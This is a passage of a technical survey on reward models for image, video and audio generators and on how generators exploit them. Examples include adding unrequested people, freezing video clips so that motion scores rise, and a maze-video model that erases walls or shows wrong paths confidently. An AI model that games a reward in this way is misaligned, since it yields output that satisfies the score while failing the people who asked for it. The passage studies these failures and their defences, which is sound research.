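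The gains in realism don't depend on those pairs. A second benchmark, EvalAlign, also supports the gains, since its faithfulness score for the HPS run rose from 0.757 to 0.930 with ArtifactReward. But both benchmarks use language models as graders, and the study has no human ratings of the trained generators' pictures. Longer training might also lead the generator to produce defects that ArtifactReward misses, since ArtifactReward was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs.

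### Rules learned from 256 choices

AutoRubric-T2I, by Kao and colleagues from the same UCLA group, extends the idea of a written question to the whole reward. It resembles the rubric rewards used in medicine, but it learns one list of rules for all prompts and weights the rules according to people's choices. It needs 256 pairs of images, whereas HPSv2 and PickScore need between 137,000 and 798,000.

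Gemini 3 Flash first looks at each pair, explains why a person preferred one image, and turns the explanation into general rules. A smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives the probability that each image satisfies each rule. Let $\Delta_j^{(i)}$ be the difference between the two images of pair $i$ on rule $j$, with the preferred image first. The weights $w_j$ minimise

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| - \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \Delta_j^{(i)}\Big).$$

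The first part of the objective penalizes each rule's weight in proportion to its size, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero. The second part is the Bradley–Terry loss for a weighted sum of rule scores. The system drops rules with negative weights, because satisfying a rule should never lower the reward. It then finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, prompts Gemini to identify what the rules missed, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

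The published rules show preferences that would not be visible in a single score. In the set learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) is for realistic, sophisticated lighting. The rule that all requested objects be present has a weight of 0.50. Another rule, which prioritizes atmosphere over literal accuracy when a picture is much more beautiful, has a weight of 0.76.

Suppose one picture satisfies the lighting rule with probability 0.9 and the object rule with probability 0.3, while a plainer picture satisfies them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. Relative to the plainer picture, the first gains 0.46 in score from its lighting and loses 0.30 for the missing object, so it scores higher on these two rules combined, and writing the rules down makes this trade-off visible but doesn't prevent it.

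The learned rules largely omit safety. Gemini was instructed to consider it, but neither set of rules for Qwen3-VL-8B penalises violent or sexual content. One rule in the set learned from PickScore's data even favours the literal request over "sanitized defaults". Perhaps few of the 256 pairs differed in safety, or people didn't judge pictures worse for unsafe content. Either way, a developer can't rely on ordinary preference data to supply a safety criterion.

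On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with experts 62.5% of the time when it used the rules, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. Without the rules it scored 26.5%, mainly because ties counted as errors. With half credit for ties it scored 58.0%, so the real gain from the rules is closer to 4.5 points. On its own test set, HPSv3 remained well ahead, at 74.0% against 63.9%.

The rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a reward. Kao and colleagues used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. On short prompts from TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions, the model scored 65.3% before training, 68.8% after training with HPSv3 and 71.6% after training with the rules learned from HPSv3's data. On short prompts from UniGenBench++, another benchmark, training with HPSv3 lowered the score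 from 61.0% to 58.8%, while training with the rules raised it to 62.7%.

In a survey, 30 graduate students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the one from AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The paper's margin of error, about four points either way, was calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the choices cover only 20 prompts. The method needs 20 model calls per image, compared with one for HPSv3.

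### A scorer trained against the generator

Fixed rules leave the generator a fixed target. A method from November 2025, shortly before the UCLA study, updates the scorer while the generator trains. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, began with PickScore and collected eight reference images per prompt from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Good reference images often got low PickScores. If the generator's pictures score higher on average than the reference images, the system treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to minimise

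$$-\mathbb{E}[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}}))].$$

Here $R$ is the scorer's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a picture is a reference image. If it gives a reference image 0.4 and a generated one 0.9, the loss is 0.92 + 2.30, or 3.22. Reversing the two scores cuts the loss to 0.62. Training the scorer to reduce this loss therefore lowers the reward for any feature that raised the generated picture's score too much, such as excessive colour, and the generator must then improve in some other way to score well.

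The table compares several ways of training Stable Diffusion 3. The last column shows the accuracy of words in the generated images. Except for the combined reward, the results in each column come from a separate run trained on that column's score.

| Training | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
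| Flow-GRPO, PickScore and text accuracy combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The KL penalty eliminated nearly nine-tenths of the gain in PickScore. The combined reward left PickScore below its starting point, so in practice the generator learned only to write text. The new method kept almost all of the gain, and human evaluators preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons. Text accuracy was scored by a fixed rule that the team couldn't retrain, so they added a reward for resembling a reference image. This version beat Flow-GRPO on aesthetics 85.3% of the time.

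The new method still had some of PickScore's bias. It won 72.6% of comparisons with the untrained generator on aesthetics, but its image quality tended to be worse. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general vision model, and trained a small layer on top of it to tell reference images from generated ones. Evaluators then preferred the trained generator to the untrained one on aesthetics (72.4%), prompt match and quality. PickScore rose only to 21.90, so a team that judged this run by PickScore would have missed most of the improvement.

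Because the reference images define quality, their flaws become part of the training target. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator's style moved towards anime. References from Qwen-Image may likewise lead the generator to copy that model's quirks along with its strengths.

### Aiming for the best available mix

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking partly to giving every prompt the same target. An accurate picture of a plain grey wall can't earn as high a beauty score as a picture of a mountain sunset. If training keeps raising the wall's score after the picture is as good as it can be, any further gains must come from the scorer's errors.

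The system replaces the common target with a Pareto frontier for each prompt. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the pictures that no other picture dominates. The system generates many pictures per prompt, finds the frontier, and trains the generator to move dominated pictures towards it.

Optimal transport matches each poorer picture with a frontier picture to move towards, minimising the total squared distance between their scores. Suppose two frontier pictures score 0.9 for beauty and 0.5 for prompt match, and 0.5 and 0.9. Two poorer pictures score 0.5 and 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.5. Pairing the two prettier pictures and the two more accurate ones gives a total squared distance of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, while the opposite pairing gives 0.72. Each poorer picture therefore moves towards a frontier picture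 with similar strengths, and no one has to choose a weight for beauty.

The criteria can conflict. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator for 400 steps on CLIP's prompt-match score alone, that score rose by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. They also consider CLIP a weak scorer because it predicted people's choices only 60.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for HPS. For weak scorers, their method computes the frontier before training. When GPT-4o detects early signs of damaged images, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. For strong scorers, the method updates the frontier during training, so the target can rise.

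Averages can hide a large loss on one score, so Ba and colleagues also count how many pictures beat the baseline on every score at once. With their method, 47.98% of pictures did so with two scores and 17.10% with four. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the figures would be 25% and about 6%. The results are therefore better than chance, but about five in six pictures still failed to improve on at least one of the four scores. Human judges preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons.

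This count catches a shortcut that raises one score and lowers another, but not a fault that all the scorers miss. The UCLA results suggest that a picture with an extra arm could beat the baseline on HPS, the aesthetic score and the detector. It could also reach the frontier and become a target for other pictures.

### Unrequested people and cartoon style

Two studies from 2026 report that image generators drift toward adding people who weren't in the prompt. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 500 steps with HPSv3 as the reward, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The picture included a person and still got a high HPSv3 score.

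Liu and colleagues saw the same thing with their own scorer, DiNa-LRM, which uses a diffusion model's internal representation of a picture instead of the finished pixels. PickScore, their reference score, rose with the reward early in training, then levelled off or fell. By step 780 the generator sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for them, and it drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't ask for realism. They show examples but don't count how often either happened.

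HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM have very different designs but were trained on the same dataset, HPDv3, so their preference for images of people may come from the data. If annotators often chose portraits over empty scenes, a scorer could learn to reward the presence of a person in itself. Comparing scores for otherwise identical pictures with and without a person would test this.

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed the drift, and they recommend adding a scorer for prompt match. But a detector that looks only for the hat and the snowball would give a full score to a picture that also contains a chef. Neither set of rules learned for Qwen3-VL-8B explicitly forbids additions, so a developer would have to add a question about whether the picture contains anything the prompt didn't request.

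## Video, speech and music: scores for other media

A video can look right in every frame and still be wrong as a video, for instance if a dropped cup floats upwards or a walking woman's legs swap places. An image reward model can't detect such faults, because it scores one picture at a time. Suppose a team scores each of a clip's $T$ frames with one and averages the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(f_t).$$

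Averaging the frames' scores does not measure motion, because shuffling the frames leaves the average unchanged. Freezing the clip on its highest-scoring frame can never lower the average and usually raises it, so training a generator on this reward favors still clips. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) reports that a generator trained on the image scorer HPSv3 tended toward still clips, and that a separate reward for motion counteracted this.

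### VideoAlign: separate scores for picture and motion

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VideoReward, a reward model that scores videos on three criteria. Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, including clarity and detail. Motion quality covers whether movement is stable, natural and present at all. Text alignment is how well the video matches the prompt. Later papers often call the model VideoAlign, after the project.

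The team used 12 generators to produce 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and formed 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different generators. Annotators picked the better clip or called a tie on each criterion. Three people judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

The model scores safety as part of visual quality rather than separately, and its instructions call for the lowest possible score if a clip has violent, political or adult content. But the team removed clips that annotators flagged as unsafe, so the model had few or no examples of the content it is supposed to penalise.

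The loss extends Bradley–Terry to ties. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ as the scores of the two clips, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}},$$

where $\theta = 5$. The chance that B wins has the same form, and the rest is the chance of a tie. Equal scores give a 67% chance of a tie. If A leads by two points, it wins 60% of the time and ties 38% of the time.

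The same annotators also rated each clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare loss functions on the same clips. The table gives accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, their test of 26,500 pairs from newer generators. The first three columns leave out ties.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Visual quality, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 73.6% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 54.2% |
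| Bradley–Terry | 77.1% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 52.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with ties | 76.3% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| The same, with separate scoring positions | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% | 59.7% |

Comparisons helped most with motion, where they added about eight points over ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators can often see a difference between two clips even when they would rate each one 3. In the last row, the model computes the visual and motion scores before it reads the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those scores.

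The scorer samples two frames per second, so it can miss brief motion faults, such as a sixth finger that appears on a hand for a tenth of a second.

The results also show that a video scorer can quickly go out of date. *VideoScore* (2024) introduced a regression model that predicts ratings on five criteria and was trained mostly on clips from early generators. It picked the better clip 71.7% of the time on GenAI-Bench, which has many short clips from that period, but only 50.2% of the time on the newer clips in VideoGen-RewardBench, no better than guessing. VideoAlign scored 73.6% on the newer clips and 72.9% on the older ones. For the older clips, the team used only its text alignment score, because the picture and motion differed too much from its training data.

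### VideoScore2: reasons before ratings

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to VideoScore, writes out its reasons before giving a rating. It keeps the criteria of visual quality and text alignment and adds physical and common-sense consistency. It drops an earlier criterion for the amount of movement because that depends mostly on the prompt, so a nearly still clip loses points only if the prompt asked for movement or the stillness looks odd.

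Fifteen annotators rated 27,168 clips from 1 to 5 on each criterion and added short comments. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the comments into full explanations and gave its own ratings without access to the human ones. The labels aren't purely human, because the team used the average when the human and model ratings differed by two points. This applied to 14% of the ratings in a sample of 14,853.

The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the explanations and then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 if all three ratings matched the labels. Each rating that was off by one point lowered the reward by 0.3, and the reward was 0 if any rating was off by more than a point.

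He and colleagues turn whole-number ratings into finer scores by multiplying the most probable rating by its probability. A 4 with a probability of 0.5 becomes 2.0, while a 3 with a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.7, so a clip with a higher rating can rank below one with a lower but more certain rating. A probability-weighted average of all five ratings would avoid this. The finer scores still raised accuracy on T2VQA-DB, a test of paired clips, from 30.2% to 50.6%, probably because whole numbers produce many ties.

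| Test | VideoScore2 | Best other scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test set, exact ratings | 44.4 | 38.4 (VideoScore v1.1) |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 51.5 | 59.7 (VideoAlign) |
| T2VQA-DB | 50.6 | 50.4 (UnifiedReward) |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 65.8 | 71.6 (VideoScore v1.1) |
| VideoPhy2, physics and prompt match | 33.6 | 37.6 (VideoPhy2's own scorer) |

VideoScore2 has the best average on the four outside tests, but a different scorer beats it on three of them. Its weakest criterion is physics, where it matched the exact human rating 39.1% of the time, compared with 38.9% for VideoScore v1.1. Before the GRPO stage, training with explanations raised exact accuracy in rating videos on the team's own test from 32.2% to 39.8%, but lowered accuracy in comparing videos on VideoGen-RewardBench from 54.7% to 50.8%.

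### Do the benchmarks test motion?

Q-Insight, an image scorer that rates sampled frames separately, averaged 46.1 on the four outside tests, second to VideoScore2 (50.4) and ahead of VideoAlign (44.7). Since an image scorer can do this well, the tests probably depend little on motion.

*IsoVRBench* (October 2026) tested this directly by changing the order of frames. Across nine video reward models, the results had rank correlations of only −0.15 to +0.37 with published benchmarks, none statistically significant. Two of the models scored 53.1% and 48.5%, close to chance. VideoAlign was clearly the best of the nine at detecting shuffled frames, but it ranked third, seventh and last on three established video reward benchmarks.

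Preference labels in those benchmarks mostly follow which generator made each clip. A predictor given only the names of the two generators beat most reward models. A scorer can therefore do well by recognising the look of clips from a good generator. This does not help in training, where the scorer has to compare several clips from the same generator.

### Clips that stop moving

Training a generator on a separate motion score can still reduce how much its clips move. *GraftOOD* (2026) trained a generator on VideoAlign's motion quality score and also tracked dynamic degree, an automatic measure of how much a clip moves. The motion score rose while dynamic degree fell.

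VideoAlign's instructions call for a lower motion quality score when a clip is largely static, but the score also covers stability, natural movement, smoothness, clean edges and the absence of blur. A nearly still clip has few chances to fail on these other five qualities, so doing well on them can offset its lack of movement. A separate score for the amount of movement would show when this happens, although a developer would still have to decide how much movement each prompt needs.

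*CoRe* (2026) measured a larger loss. It trained a generator for 1,000 steps against a frozen reward model that scores a clip's compressed representation instead of its pixels. The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated clips at 0.753 and real ones at 0.554. The generator also kept training on ordinary video during this run. Without that training, clips began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

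Liu and colleagues had found another trade-off. They trained a generator on pairs of clips that VideoAlign had ranked by the plain average of its three scores. In one version, the KL penalty almost vanished for the noisiest stages of generation. By VideoAlign's scores, that version beat the original generator on visual quality in 88% of comparisons and on motion in 91%, but on text alignment in only 28%. With a constant penalty, the figures were 91%, 81% and 68%. VideoAlign ranked the training pairs and also scored these results, so its errors could inflate them. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoAlign can keep giving high scores after people see a marked fall in quality.

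### Keeping good clips close together

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the Bradley–Terry loss, which separates good clips from bad ones but does not limit how far apart two good clips can score. If a few good clips share a shortcut feature, the scorer may rate them far above the rest, and training then pushes the generator towards that feature.

The team asked annotators only whether a clip passes or fails on each criterion, such as deformed bodies or implausible physics. Five annotators agreed more often on these verdicts than on comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.35. Any passing clip can then form a training pair with any failing one, even from a different prompt. For two passing clips, the loss is

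$$-\tfrac12 \log\sigma(\Delta r) - \tfrac12 \log\sigma(-\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by three points.

Lian and colleagues don't treat two failing clips as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. They also advise against treating two passing clips as a tie unless passing means that the clips are practically equal in quality. Such equality is plausible when the criterion is whether a hand has five fingers, but not when it is beauty.

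They used each scorer to train HunyuanVideo, an open video generator. Human Fidelity is an automatic score for correct anatomy, clothing and identity.

| Reward for the generator | Scorer accuracy | Human Fidelity | VideoAlign motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | – | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward with all ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
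| SoliReward with passing ties only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The three SoliReward scorers differ by less than one point in accuracy, yet the last one trained a noticeably better generator.

The comparison with VideoAlign is less convincing. Training directly on VideoAlign's motion score raised that score only half as much as training on SoliReward did. A well-tuned run should do best on its own target, so the VideoAlign run may have used unsuitable settings or stopped too early. It is also unclear whether the clips kept moving, which a measurement of dynamic degree would show. Anatomy, clothing and identity are easier to keep correct in a still clip, and the GraftOOD experiment showed that VideoAlign's motion score can rise as movement disappears.

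### Other defences for video

Many teams use several scores so that each limits the effect of the others. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) uses a fixed-weight sum of VideoAlign's three scores. *KVPO* (2026) takes its motion and text alignment scores from VideoAlign and its visual quality score from HPSv3, averaged over frames. It also adds a KL penalty and skips the update when no new candidate clip scores higher than the reference clip.

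*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) found that combining scores doesn't remove shortcuts, because a generator can still improve whichever score is easiest to raise. Late in training, a score may also stop distinguishing one clip from another. The paper's method, TaRoS, changes how the scores are combined during training and gives less influence to those that have levelled off.

GraftOOD's remedy is to mix clips unlike the generator's own output into training. Using a larger share of these clips restored more movement but lowered the scores from HPSv3 and VisionReward, another preference model. CoRe instead retrains the reward model alongside the generator, much as Mao and colleagues did for images.

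A program can replace the scorer if the task has a definite answer. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to make videos of an agent solving a maze. With a vision-language model as the judge, the generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths. Checking the path with a program removed that error, but the generator could also exploit the reward by erasing walls in later frames, so the final reward also checked that the maze stayed the same.

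### Audiobox Aesthetics: four scores for sound

*Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that rates speech, music and other sounds on four criteria. Production quality is technical quality, including clarity, and production complexity is the number of components in the recording. Enjoyment is the listener's subjective experience, and usefulness is how likely someone is to use the recording as source material.

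The team collected three ratings from 1 to 10 for each of 97,000 clips, split evenly between speech, music and other sounds. They hired 158 raters, each of whom had to reach a correlation above 0.7 with experts' scores for production quality and complexity. They did not test raters this way on enjoyment and usefulness, which are matters of taste.

The model turns a recording into a vector by averaging a speech network's outputs over time and across layers, then predicts the ratings from that vector by regression. It splits long recordings into ten-second pieces and averages their scores, so it can't assess whether a song's last chorus fits its first verse. The rating guidelines for production quality mention spatial placement, but the model converts all audio to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second, which removes stereo information and frequencies above 8,000 Hz.

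The table shows how closely two of the scores correlate with people's ratings of overall quality, recording by recording. It leaves out one competing model's result on English speech because that model had been trained on the test recordings.

| Test recordings | Production quality | Enjoyment | Best other scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 (SQUIM) |
| Chinese speech | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 (UTMOSv2) |
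| Sound effects | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.65 (PAM) |
| Music | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 (PAM) |

A model for all kinds of sound did better on speech than scorers built for speech, even in Chinese, although its training data was mostly English. It did worse than PAM on music and sound effects. Tjandra and colleagues suspect this is because they trained it on no synthetic audio, while four-fifths of those test clips were synthetic. That can't be the whole explanation, since the speech tests also included synthetic voices. For sound effects, people's enjoyment ratings had a correlation of only 0.58 with overall quality, so even a perfect predictor of enjoyment would have scored below PAM.

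The lack of synthetic training data matters more when the scores serve as a reward, because all of a generator's output is synthetic. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants trained on natural recordings with Meta's labels and had to predict the same four ratings for generated speech, music and sound.

The four scores also overlap more than their names suggest. On music, the usefulness predictor matched human ratings of production quality slightly better (0.594) than the production-quality predictor did (0.587). Complexity is different from the other three, but in speech it correlated negatively with quality (−0.19 in English and −0.32 in Chinese). Averaging all four scores would reward a speech generator for adding background music.

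### Intelligible words and hostile voices

For speech, clarity also means intelligibility, or whether a listener can make out the words. Production quality includes the clarity of the recording, but the model receives no script and so can't check the words against it. A common check is to run the recording through a speech recogniser and compute the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words missing} + \text{words added}}{\text{words in the script}}.$$

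If the script is "take two tablets at night" and the voice says "take ten tablets at night", the word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. The recording may sound flawless and pleasant but still be dangerous. The error rate is also flawed, because a wrong dose counts the same as any other wrong word and the recogniser's mistakes are included.

A transcript also loses tone of voice. "Well, aren't you clever" can be a compliment or a sneer, but a text classifier such as Perspective gives both the same score. None of Audiobox's four criteria covers toxicity, so a clearly recorded threat could get a high mark for production quality.

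*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) labels toxicity in recorded speech in 30 languages, with 20,000 utterances for English and Spanish and 4,000 for the other 28 languages. Its audio classifier had, on average, twice the F1 of a wordlist-based classifier covering a similar number of languages. The audio classifier performed about as well as trainable text classifiers while covering more than ten times as many languages.

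That is strong evidence for wider language coverage, but not for detecting hostile tone. If tone often decided whether speech was toxic, an audio classifier that used it well should beat text classifiers, not just match them. Either most of the toxicity lies in the words, or the classifier makes little use of the voice. Recording the same sentences in friendly and hostile tones would help distinguish these explanations.

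### Omni-Reward: a criterion in free text

VideoAlign and Audiobox fix their criteria before training. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instead lets the user write a criterion, which the scorer takes as input along with the prompt and the output. It aims to do this for text, images, video and sound. For example, a user could ask which of two recordings of a story is more likely to send a child to sleep.

The training data has 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. To make the second kind, the team had GPT-4o write a criterion for an existing pair that would favour one of the two outputs, along with the matching label. The team trained two models on this data, a discriminative Bradley–Terry model and a generative one.

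If GPT-4o usually wrote criteria that favoured the output people already liked better, a scorer could ignore the criteria and still get most labels right. Scoring the same pair under two opposite criteria would reveal this, because the preferred output should change. The pairs are also unevenly spread across media, with about 24,000 of the 69,000 for text generation, 17,000 for image generation and 28,000 for everything else.

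A written criterion also can't give a scorer knowledge it lacks. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) cites AnimeReward, a specialised scorer whose creators found that general video reward models miss what matters in anime, particularly the drawing style and whether a character looks the same throughout. A user could ask a general scorer to check for both, but it might have learned too little about anime to judge them.

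Results for UnifiedReward, a general scorer for images and video, suggest that it does poorly partly because its ratings are too coarse. When Lian and colleagues tested scorers on physics and deformed bodies in pairs of clips from recent generators, UnifiedReward was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for VideoAlign and 80.1% for their own scorer. Much of that gap comes from ties, because UnifiedReward gives only a few distinct ratings. In He and colleagues' test, which compared ratings instead of pairs, its correlation with people on physics was 0.54, slightly above VideoScore2's 0.53. On text alignment, its correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.63 for VideoScore2.
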